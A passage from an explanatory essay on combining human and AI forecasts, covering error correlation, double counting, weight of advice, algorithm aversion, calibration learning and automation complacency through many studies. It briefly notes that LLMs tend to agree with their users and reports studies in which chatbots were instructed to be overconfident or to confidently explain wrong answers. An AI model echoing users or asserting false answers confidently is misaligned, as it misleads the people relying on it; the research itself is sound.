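|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 5.1 | 42% | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 5.6 | 40% | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 14% | 5.9 | 37% | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 6.0 | 31% | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | −30% | 5.7 | 13% | 6.0 |

Combining a worse estimate with a better one can improve accuracy because errors in different directions partly cancel out. This is why Alur and colleagues' AI forecaster was worth giving some weight alongside the more accurate market price. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

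The weight on your estimate falls to zero when r equals s_a / s_h, here 6 / 10, and becomes negative above that. With r at 0.8, if you estimate 50% and the AI estimates 40%, the best combination is 37%, which is further from your estimate than the AI's is. This makes sense when you and the AI tend to make the same mistakes and yours are bigger, because the gap between your estimates then shows the direction of the shared mistake. Using a negative weight requires very good evidence about r.

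So each side is right under different conditions. Preemption is right when r is about s_a / s_h, because your estimate then adds nothing to the AI's. When r is lower, it is better to weigh the two. The total evidence view is the more general theory, since it allows your estimate a weight of zero when the evidence supports that, while preemption allows no other weight. But preemption may still be the better advice for people who are much less accurate than the AI. If your typical error is 10 points and the best weight for your estimate is 21%, ignoring it raises the error of your final forecast from 5.6 to 6.0. Splitting the difference with the AI gives an error of 6.3 when r is 0.2 and 7.2 when r is 0.6, so copying the AI is better in both cases.

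The advice changes for someone whose typical error is 7 points. If r is 0.2, copying the AI gives an error of 6.0, while simply averaging the two forecasts gives about 5.0, which is about the best possible. A superforecaster who defers completely to an AI forecaster is probably ignoring useful information.

### Why the correlation is hard to know

You can't look up r, the correlation between the AI's errors and yours, the way you can look up the AI's accuracy, because r also depends on you. To measure it, you would have to write down your own forecasts before seeing the AI's and wait for the questions to resolve. If you did this for 30 questions and found a correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.66. That range includes both 0.2, where your forecast should get 21% of the weight, and 0.6, where it should get none. With 100 questions, the interval would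 still run from 0.22 to 0.55. By then the company may have released a new version with a different r, and r is probably different for elections and for oil prices.

It is much easier to see how often you and the AI agree than how accurate the AI is, but when you agree, you may both be close to the truth or both be making the same mistake. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study someone who knows their own accuracy and how closely their forecasts match the AI's, but not how closely the AI's forecasts match reality. They ask when this person can use the AI and be guaranteed to do better than without it.

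If the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, so that the AI tends to be too low when the person is too high, using the AI's forecast can be guaranteed to help as long as it has some minimum relationship to the truth. The person can adjust their forecast slightly in the direction of whatever in the AI's forecast they could not have predicted from their own. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee requires the AI to be better, or the person to be worse, by enough to offset their shared mistakes. Without uncertainty about the AI's performance, any new information in its forecast would help. A published track record removes part of this uncertainty, so users of a well-tested forecaster are better off than the person Byun and Wilder describe.

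They also measured the correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. It was 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments, where people and the model predicted the size of the effects. On ForecastBench questions it was 0.96, which would mean that human forecasts add almost nothing to the model's, but there is probably something wrong with those data. The human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5's had 0.451, while answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. If some outcomes were reversed, for instance, both sets of forecasts would show the same huge errors, and the correlation would look much too high.

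The survey results include a case where a less accurate forecaster was more useful. When Byun and Wilder prompted the model to reason as a contrarian, its average squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the correlation between its errors and human errors fell from 0.22 to −0.34. As a result, the error of the combined human and AI predictions fell slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0049. This was the only one of twelve attempts in which changing the prompt made a positive correlation negative, so users can't count on getting independent forecasts by asking for them.

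### Double counting

A weighted average always falls between the two forecasts. Averaging probabilities can be too cautious, because two people with separate evidence for the same event should often end up more confident than either was alone. But people may also be tempted to become more confident when both forecasts rest on the same evidence, which doesn't justify it.

Suppose a certain kind of event happens 20% of the time, and you raise your estimate for one case to 60% after reading the news. You then ask an AI forecaster, which finds the same articles and also returns 60%. The news raised the odds from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of 6. If you treat the AI forecast as independent, you multiply by 6 again and get odds of 9:1, or 90%. But both forecasts use the same articles, so the right answer is still 60%. If 60% is right, forecasting 90% worsens your expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.33.

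If the AI had instead found completely different but equally strong articles, the correct forecast would have been 90%. If half the strength of its evidence had been new to you, the correct forecast would have been about 79%. The same two forecasts can therefore justify anything from 60% to 90%, depending on how much of the AI's evidence is new to you, which you can't tell from the forecasts alone.

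A second, independent judgment can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has looked at a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 83%. If their mistakes are not independent, for example because both are reading the same blurry X-ray, the chance could still be close to 6.5%.

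Philosophers disagree about whether double counting is a good argument for preemption. Grundmann thinks it is one of the mistakes Sara risks. Jäger replies that learning that an expert reached your conclusion partly for your reason gives you a new reason, because the expert's agreement is distinct from your original reason. He has a point, but it doesn't justify a forecast of 90%. If you weren't sure you had understood the articles, the AI's 60% is some evidence that you had. You can then hold your 60% more firmly, and you should be slower to change it when someone challenges your reading.

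If an AI forecaster has copied a prediction market's price, a user who combines its forecast with that price counts the same traders' judgments twice. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that human forecasts can also reach an LLM through its training data, so the LLM may have been exposed to a market forecast even if its rationale doesn't mention one.

### When an AI's help makes judgment worse

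Double counting can be bad enough that people would do better without the AI. Amin and colleagues split the effect of an AI's help into two parts:

improvement = value the AI adds to what you know − penalty for misusing it

The value of an AI's estimate is how much your average squared error would fall if you combined the estimate perfectly with your own information. The penalty for combining them imperfectly is the average squared distance between that ideal estimate and the one you actually make. If the penalty is larger than the value, the AI makes your estimates worse, even if its own are accurate.

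To work out when this happens, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of equally good clues about some quantity. You and the AI each have some of the clues and average the ones you have. Information overlap is the share of the AI's clues that you already have. An AI system can become more accurate by making better use of clues you already have, so a higher leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee that it has become more useful to an expert. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mostly on the subject and stays about the same as AI improves, because a better system draws more clues from the same pool. Overlap would change if AI systems gained access to a new kind of data, such as readings from new sensors.

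A perfectly rational person can't lose by seeing the AI's estimate, since they can always ignore it. Amin and colleagues are more interested in someone who treats the AI's clues as if they were all new, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect and have found in experiments. Let P be the strength of what everyone knows in advance, H the strength of your own clues, A the strength of the AI's and λ the overlap. If T = P + H + A, this person's average squared error is

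1/T + 2λA/T²

With no overlap, the second term is zero and the mistake adds no error. The person's error would be 1/(P + H) without the AI, and the AI's error would be 1/(P + A) without the person. Comparing these two errors with the combined error shows who should make the estimate. The table gives the results when P and H are both 1, so an AI strength of 1 means the AI has as much evidence as the person.

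| Overlap | You alone do best | You with the AI's help do best | The AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Strength below 1.55 | Strength above 1.55 |
| 67% | Strength below 0.68 | Strength from 0.68 to 1.10 | Strength above 1.10 |
| 85% | Strength below 1 | Never | Strength above 1 |

Below 50% overlap, even people who ignore the overlap are better off with the AI's help. Above 50%, a weak AI makes their forecasts worse because it mostly repeats what they already know. Above a higher threshold, 75% in this example, working together is never the best option, however strong the AI is. The harm is fairly small, since even at 85% overlap the AI's help never raises the person's average squared error by more than about 7%.

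Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, leaving the estimate to the AI will eventually be best. The second condition matters because, in the same model, a person who correctly allows for the overlap never does worse than the AI alone. They also assume that the AI averages its clues without mistakes, so their model leaves out cases where a person notices that the AI has misread an article or answered a slightly different question.

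The model also explains why your weight in Bates and Granger's formula fell to zero at a correlation of 0.6. If errors come only from missing clues, the share of your evidence that the AI also has is r × s_h / s_a. With errors of 10 and 6 points, that share is a third at a correlation of 0.2. At 0.6, the AI has all of your evidence, plus a good deal that you don't have. Sara is in this position with Einstein, and the formula leads to Grundmann's conclusion that she should simply adopt his view. The share can't exceed 100%, so a correlation of 0.8 would mean that at least one of you is misusing the evidence, for example by overreacting to the same headlines.

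A correlation is hard to estimate, but you can often guess roughly how much of your evidence an AI forecaster has by looking through its rationale and sources for the facts behind your own opinion. If they are all there, you probably have little to add. If something important is missing, you can add it to the question and run the forecast again, as Lange also suggests. For example, a manager could tell the system that the main supplier has already missed two deadlines. The system then has all of the manager's evidence, and if it uses the new fact properly, the manager can reasonably adopt the new forecast.

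When you do this, it is better to supply the fact without your own probability, since LLMs tend to agree with their users, and an echo of your opinion would look like confirmation. The method also works only for evidence that you can put into words and are free to share. A negotiator may sense that the other side is bluffing, or may have seen a confidential offer, and neither will be in the AI's forecast. Such evidence is the best reason to give your own view some weight even when the AI is usually more accurate than you are.

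## Whether people give AI forecasts the right weight

If your typical error is 10 percentage points and an AI forecaster's is 6, you should usually move at least about three quarters of the way from your own estimate to the AI's. In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people shown forecasts that supposedly came from an AI system moved only about 40% of the way on average. That looks like underreliance, though it depends on how one calculates the average. Other experiments suggest that people follow the AI on the wrong questions, which may be a bigger problem.

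### How far people move toward the advice

Researchers usually ask for a first estimate, show the advice and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI forecast of 10% and ends at 15% has moved 25 of the 30 points between the two forecasts, which is a weight of 0.83. Ignoring the AI forecast gives a weight of 0 and copying it gives 1.

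Liu and Sinchaisri used an online game to measure how much weight people give to advice from AI and from human experts. The 69 players acted as city managers and forecast things like the number of applications to a grant program. The researchers had fixed all the advice in advance, but labeled it as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The label made little difference. Players gave the advice an average weight of 0.38 when it was attributed to the city's AI system, 0.41 for the personal AI assistant and 0.44 for the human expert.

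A second calculation from the same rounds gives weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. The first method averages everyone's ratios. The second fits one weight to all the rounds together, so rounds where the advice was far from the first estimate count for more. If someone ignores advice that differs from their estimate by 10, but moves 80 toward advice that differs by 100, the average of their two ratios is 0.40 and the fitted weight is 0.79. The same behavior can therefore look like serious underreliance or nearly the right weight, depending on the method.

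We can't tell from either number whether people would have done better with a different weight, because that depends on how accurate the advice was. In one round of the game, players saw recommendations from two AI systems, and their final forecasts were off by 30.3 on average. If they had ignored their own estimates and averaged the two recommendations, they would have been off by 25.0. This is some evidence that players relied too little on the advice, but it comes from one round per player, and the researchers had chosen the quality of the advice.

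These averages also leave out people who never look at the advice. In ten rounds, players had to type a code within a few seconds to see what the personal AI recommended. They saw it in 51% of the rounds with a four-character code and 25% of those with a ten-character code, partly because some ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 players never saw it. A forecast that takes five minutes and costs $8 is more trouble than typing ten characters, so some of the underreliance on AI forecasters probably comes from people never asking for a forecast.

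How much people say they trust an AI system is a poor guide to what they do. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their human instructors more than AI but relied more on AI, because nobody would judge them for asking. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated LLM advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donations were similar with an LLM adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. The LLMs and humans recommended almost the same donation, about £36, which may explain why the choice of adviser made little difference.

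### Why a single forecast can't be "wrong advice"

Many studies count how often people accept wrong advice (overreliance) and reject right advice (underreliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 used this approach. One flaw is that if you and the AI both start with the same wrong answer and you keep it, you count as overrelying, even though the AI didn't change your mind.

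Another 10 of the experiments avoided this problem by measuring both how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one and how often they kept a right answer when the AI's was wrong.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a trivia tournament for 23 experienced players. Each team gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer, and in 1.7% of cases a wrong AI answer misled them. But when one of the AI systems gave the same wrong answer as the team's first, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this.

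Counting how often people adopt wrong answers is a poor way to measure overreliance on forecasts, because a 70% forecast isn't right or wrong the way a trivia answer is. If forecasts above 50% counted as right whenever the event happened, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts would be "wrong" 30% of the time, and a person who sensibly adopted all of them would seem to be overrelying in 30% of cases. This method would also miss most of what people do with forecasts. For example, someone who moves from 40% to 10% has changed their mind a great deal, but both numbers count as "no".

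To find out whether people give AI forecasts the right weight, a researcher has to score people's predictions over many questions and compare those scores with the scores they could have achieved using the same information.

### Following too often or on the wrong questions

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison in a way that separates two mistakes. Suppose you and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 80% of the time on 60 of them and only 30% of the time on the other 40. You follow it on 70 questions, but you are bad at telling which ones it is good at, so your 70 include 45 of the 60 and 25 of the 40.

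| What you do | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Always keep your own answer | 40 |
| Follow the AI on 70 questions, as described | 57 |
| Always copy the AI | 60 |
| Follow it on 70 questions, chosen as well as possible | 72 |
| Follow it only on the 60 it is good at | 76 |

You fall 19 answers short of the best possible result. You lose 4 of those answers, the difference between 76 and 72, by following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. You lose the other 15 by following it on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by 16, the number of answers a perfectly rational person would gain over someone who always copies the AI, to compare experiments with different tasks and payoffs.

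Guo and colleagues then reanalyzed three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that people relied on the AI too much when it explained its answers. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed it too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If this is typical, telling people to trust AI more, or to trust it less, won't help much, and they would benefit more from knowing where it tends to fail.

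In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that a perfectly rational person who saw both the AI's answer and the human's would have done barely better than one who saw only the AI's. Experiments like this can't show whether people and AI work well together, because the best strategy is to copy the AI.

The framework also works with probabilities, because it uses the experiment's own scoring rule. The third experiment asked people for the chance that a defendant would be arrested again, and for a yes-or-no prediction. On Guo and colleagues' scale, people did better when they gave probabilities. But the framework assumes that the ideal person picks either their own answer or the AI's. A forecaster can also choose a number in between, which can beat both, so this ideal may be too low a standard for forecasts.

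Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that such measures only make sense once someone has defined the decision. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI system which of two paths is shorter as a storm approaches. The AI answers correctly and the hiker takes that path, but finds no shelter there, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. Forecasting questions are better defined than most decisions because they have a date and resolution rules. But a philanthropist could give the right weight to the 7% chance that colds will halve and still make a bad decision, for example if reducing colds by a fifth would have justified the cost.

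### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In the 2010s, researchers worried mainly that people relied too little on algorithms. Statistical formulas had beaten human judges by about 10% on average across 136 studies of health and behavior, yet people often preferred the humans. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, suspected that people forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's. If you choose a new route to work and get stuck in traffic, you will probably shrug it off, but if your GPS chose the route, you may stop using the GPS.

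In their first study, 361 people predicted how well business school students had done, using data from the students' applications. Some participants first saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model along with the true results. Others saw how well their own forecasts did, and the rest saw both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

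People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies of this kind, with 2,367 participants in all. In one study, people chose between the model and another participant instead of themselves, and those who had seen the model's forecasts were still less likely to choose it.

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published a paper with the opposite message, *Algorithm appreciation: People prefer algorithmic to human judgment*. The two findings are compatible. Liu and Sinchaisri describe aversion as a response to seeing an algorithm make errors, and appreciation as a preference people have under some conditions. Dietvorst and colleagues also thought people might trust an algorithm until they saw it perform.

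This is a particular problem for probability forecasts, because even a perfect forecaster will often appear to fail. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 unrelated events a 10% chance, there is an 88% chance that at least one will happen.

The participants in the 2015 study had to choose one set of forecasts for all ten students. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Small changes do little harm. If the best forecast is the AI's 10% and you change it to 12%, your expected Brier score (lower is better) gets worse by only 0.0004. Letting people adjust a good forecast is therefore a reasonable way to persuade them to use it, as long as the adjustments stay small.

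### Forecasting with a good or an overconfident assistant

The algorithms in those studies only produced a number, while an LLM can discuss a question with its user. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether this helps. In November 2023, they asked 991 people to predict six numbers for the end of the year, including the dollar's value in rubles, the number of commercial flights and the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean.

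All participants could consult an assistant throughout. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, for instance by starting from base rates. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that refused to make forecasts.

The table shows errors scaled so they can be compared across questions. Lower numbers are better. The last two columns use each group's median forecast for each question instead of individual forecasts.

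| Assistant | Individual error | Without the Bitcoin question | Error of group median | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Compared with the control group, errors were 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one, and the difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. This is strange, because the overconfident assistant was much less accurate. When the researchers asked both assistants directly for the number of migrants, the good one's answer was 20% too high and the overconfident one's was 471% too high.

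A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, explains much of this. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price and gave numbers that were far too low. The overconfident assistant encouraged higher numbers, which happened to help. Without this question, errors fell by 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. This result is more plausible, but also more tentative, because Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data.

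It is surprising that an assistant with such bad forecasts helped at all. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that most people have little idea how many commercial flights there are, so even a bad estimate can keep them from guessing wildly. The overconfident assistant's forecast of flights was 46% too high, yet its users had the smallest errors of any group on that question.

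The experiment has two important limitations. Participants had their assistants from the start and made no estimates before using them, so nobody can calculate how much weight they gave the advice. The control group also had an AI assistant, though a weak one, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with no AI.

Schoenegger and colleagues had also predicted that the assistants would make people's forecasts more alike. If everyone takes the same number from an assistant, their mistakes no longer cancel out, so each person's forecasts could improve while the group's median gets worse. The group with the overconfident assistant had the best median across all six questions, but clearly the worst without the Bitcoin question. The group with the good assistant did at least as well as the control group either way, so there is no sign here that good AI advice damages a crowd's forecasts.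 Six questions are too few to settle this, especially when one of them reverses the result for the overconfident assistant.

The assistants also helped skilled and unskilled forecasters about equally, though the skill test was very short. Schoenegger and colleagues warn that the benefit of combining people and AI could be temporary. They write that a human partner could make the difference in chess only between about 1994 and 2004, after which the machines were much stronger. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access in their experiment, and today's best AI forecasters are far more accurate, so it is now much harder to do better than copying the AI.

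### Copying the AI, confirming a guess or arguing with it

A newer pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), compared people who used AI with people who didn't and with the AI alone. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley and put them in teams of three. Each team discussed ten questions drawn from a pool of 30 live contracts on the prediction market Polymarket, and then each member gave their own forecast. Some teams had no AI, and others had one of four LLMs, from a small open model to Gemini 3 Pro. Scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 25.

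| Forecasters | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Copied the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Argued with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 |

The people who argued with the AI questioned its reasoning and considered what the market might have missed. On average, they did better than any of the four models did alone, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Those who used the AI to confirm a guess did worse than people with no AI, and worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. If you start at 70% for an event that doesn't happen, and a chatbot's agreement takes you to 90%, your score on that question worsens from 49 to 81. The trivia teams made a similar mistake when an AI system agreed with their wrong first answer. Becoming more confident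 because an AI agrees also resembles double counting, since the AI may have seen only the same evidence you did.

The 42 people who had AI scored about 13.6 on average, where lower is better. This was slightly better than the 14.7 of people without AI, but far worse than the 5.5 of the AI alone. Most participants would have done better by submitting the model's forecasts unchanged.

This finding is tentative. Ming sorted people into the three styles after the fact, based on how they had worked, and doesn't say whether whoever sorted them knew their scores. Two of the groups had only nine people, and because teammates discussed the same questions, nine people may amount to only a few independent cases. Those who argued with the AI also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking. People with these traits forecast better in the teams without AI too, so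 those who argued with the AI may already have been better forecasters.

Some of the numbers are also odd. The people labeled as copying the AI scored 10.4, when copying it should have given them a score close to its 5.5. They may have asked the question differently, or changed the answer more than the label suggests. The nine people who argued with the AI had very similar scores, with a 95% confidence interval for their average of 3.5 to 4.1. Luck normally spreads scores on ten questions much more widely. Someone who gives a 4% chance to each of ten events will score 0.2 if none of them happens and 9.4 if one does. Since the contracts were live, anyone could have looked up the market price, and copying it would have given a score of about 3.5. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger study that will assign people to styles where possible.

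A separate group of 30 people worked with a small model that asked them questions instead of giving its answers. Nine of them (30%) argued with the AI, compared with nine of 42 (21%) in the main study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who would otherwise have copied the AI scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI. Almost everyone rated this version 1 or 2 out of 10. Withholding answers may make some people think harder, but it takes a good forecast away from those who would have used it.

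### Learning to read an AI's confidence

People could learn to correct an AI forecaster instead of learning when to ignore it. If they notice that its 90% forecasts come true only 75% of the time, they can treat the next one as 75%. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to do this from experience. The 200 participants watched a one-second animation of colored dots, then saw an AI's judgment of which color had the most dots and how confident the AI was. They said whether they thought the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

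The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task. Its confidence was a sensible guide to its accuracy in one version, too high in another and too low in a third. In the fourth, its confidence was backward, so the AI was probably wrong when its confidence was high.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 62% | 86% |
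| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Backward | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI within 50 trials. Learning was much harder when the AI's confidence was backward, so that it was more confident when it was more likely to be wrong, and 44% of the people who saw that version never really learned to use its confidence.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple formula. If the AI states a confidence of c and the person thinks it is right with probability v, then

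log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. Accepting the AI's stated confidence unchanged corresponds to b = 0 and w = 1. Squaring the odds, a simple correction that some AI forecasters apply to their own output, corresponds to b = 0 and w = 2. People began with too much general trust. When the AI reported 50% confidence, they thought it was about 65% likely to be right. b then fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one.

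This is much harder to learn in forecasting. The participants got feedback within seconds, and the AI's confidence was so informative that an ideal observer could have judged correctly 97% of the time. A user of AI forecasts may wait months for each outcome and need well over a hundred outcomes to detect overconfidence. Most people would do better to look up a published record of the system's calibration and use it to correct the next forecast.

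People also need to judge how confident to be in their own answers, and working with an AI can distort that judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI, then 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and was about 80% confident on average. People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's, and in the final 40 questions it was still closer than it had been at the start.

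Participants' accuracy did not change. Without the AI's help, they were right about 64% of the time. At that accuracy, someone who becomes 80% confident has an expected Brier score of 0.256, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Moving toward 80% would help someone who started at 95%, but only because they were even more overconfident before. Everyone in the experiment worked with the AI at some point, so practice might explain part of the change.

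The drift was weaker when people learned after every question whether they had been right, and with that feedback it did not clearly last once the AI was gone. Forecasters usually get feedback late, if at all, so they may be more vulnerable. Writing down your own forecast before looking at the AI's is sensible, but it doesn't prevent the drift, since participants did this on every question and their confidence still drifted. It does give you a record to score later, and those scores are a better guide to how much weight your forecasts deserve than how sure you feel.

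## Why people stop checking forecasts that are usually right

Someone who starts using an AI forecaster may read the full rationale behind every forecast for the first few weeks. After a hundred forecasts with nothing obviously wrong, they will probably just read the number. Some of this drop in checking is sensible, because checking takes time. It becomes complacency when they check less than the system's remaining errors warrant.

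The errors worth checking for are mistakes in how the forecast was made, such as a misread article, an old poll treated as new, or an answer to a slightly different question. A careful reader can find these long before anyone knows the outcome.

### What control rooms taught engineers

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when computers took over much of the routine work in industrial plants and cockpits. Operators still had to watch the automatic system and step in when it failed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people can't do this job well. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

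An alarm can replace a human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Bainbridge also saw a deeper problem in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. She called this "an impossible task", since the operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. Users of AI forecasts are in much the same position. A person who would have guessed 40% can reject an absurd number, but has little basis for saying that a 7% forecast should have been 12%.

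Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because they can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. Faults in LLM forecasts also tend to be hard to notice, because a forecast based on a misread article comes with a rationale as fluent as any other.

People stop checking forecasts when they are busy as well as when they are bored. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. For example, an analyst might have twenty forecasts to review and a report due this afternoon. Her boss will notice today if she neglects the report, but probably nothing will happen if she neglects the forecasts. She will also learn from experience to see checking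 as pointless, because she will rarely find a mistake. If 1% of forecasts contain an error and a careful reading finds half of them, she will read 200 forecasts on average for each error she finds.

High trust is therefore only part of the explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite John Lee and Katrina See's influential 2004 paper on trust in automation for the point that reliance doesn't simply rise and fall with trust. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Telling the analyst to be more skeptical won't help much if she still has twenty forecasts to check in one afternoon.

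### When a check is worth its cost

Whether she should check a forecast depends on four things. Checking pays when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose an undetected error costs $10,000, and a check costs $100 and finds half of all errors. If 5% of forecasts contain an error, a check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $250 on average, more than it costs. If only 1% do, it saves $50, less than it costs. The break-even point is an error rate of 2%.

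The table shows what happens over 1,000 forecasts if someone checks all of them when checking pays and none of them when it doesn't.

| Error rate | Does checking pay? | Errors caught | Errors missed | Cost of missed errors and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 25 | 25 | $350,000 |
| 3% | Yes | 15 | 15 | $250,000 |
| 1.9% | No | 0 | 19 | $190,000 |
| 1% | No | 0 | 10 | $100,000 |

When the system's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the total cost falls by more than two thirds, so it is reasonable to stop checking. But the checks used to catch half the errors, and now they all get through. Just below the break-even point, a better system can therefore let more errors through than a worse one did, as the rows for 3% and 1.9% show. The user is still better off overall, but may be unpleasantly surprised by how bad the errors are when they finally surface.

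Skipping checks to save money becomes complacency when people also skip the checks that are worth making. If an error would cost $100,000 instead of $10,000, the break-even error rate drops to 0.2%, and a $100 check of a system with a 1% error rate saves $500 on average. Someone who has spent a year reading only the forecasts' numbers may well skip this check too.

The calculation also depends on the error rate, which people learn by checking. If the company releases a new version and errors return to 5%, a user who no longer checks will lose $500 per forecast, when checking would have kept the total cost to $350. Waiting for outcomes is a slow way to notice the change, since it can take well over a hundred to expose poor calibration.

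Random spot checks are a cheap way to track the error rate. Checking one forecast in five costs an average of $20 per forecast. Over 1,000 forecasts, this should find about one error if the error rate is 1% and about five if it is 5%, usually enough to tell the two rates apart. Checking one in twenty costs only $5 per forecast, but has a 28% chance of finding no errors even if the rate has risen to 5%.

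Checking an AI forecast thoroughly is expensive compared with buying the forecast. Alexander's forecast about the common cold cost $8, but reading its 212 sources would take about seven hours at two minutes each. A cheaper check can be better value even if it catches fewer errors. Suppose a second AI system also charges $8 and catches only 10% of the first one's errors, because the two tend to make the same mistakes. With $10,000 at stake, this check is worth buying if the error rate is above 0.8%, while the $100 check needs a rate above 2%. The advantage shrinks if the two forecasts often differ for no good reason and someone has to investigate each time.

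### How people treat wrong answers

In 2026, two research teams deliberately gave people wrong AI answers to see how many they would accept. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a Wharton School study, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 238 people could consult ChatGPT on any puzzle, and 121 others worked without it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and confidently explain the tempting wrong one on the rest.

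Participants in Shaw and Nave's study consulted the chatbot slightly more than half the time. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles, while people with AI solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

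The 80% figure probably overstates how gullible people are in general, because it covers only cases where someone chose to ask, and people who already knew the answer had less reason to do so. Most people would also have expected correct answers to short puzzles, based on their experience with ChatGPT.

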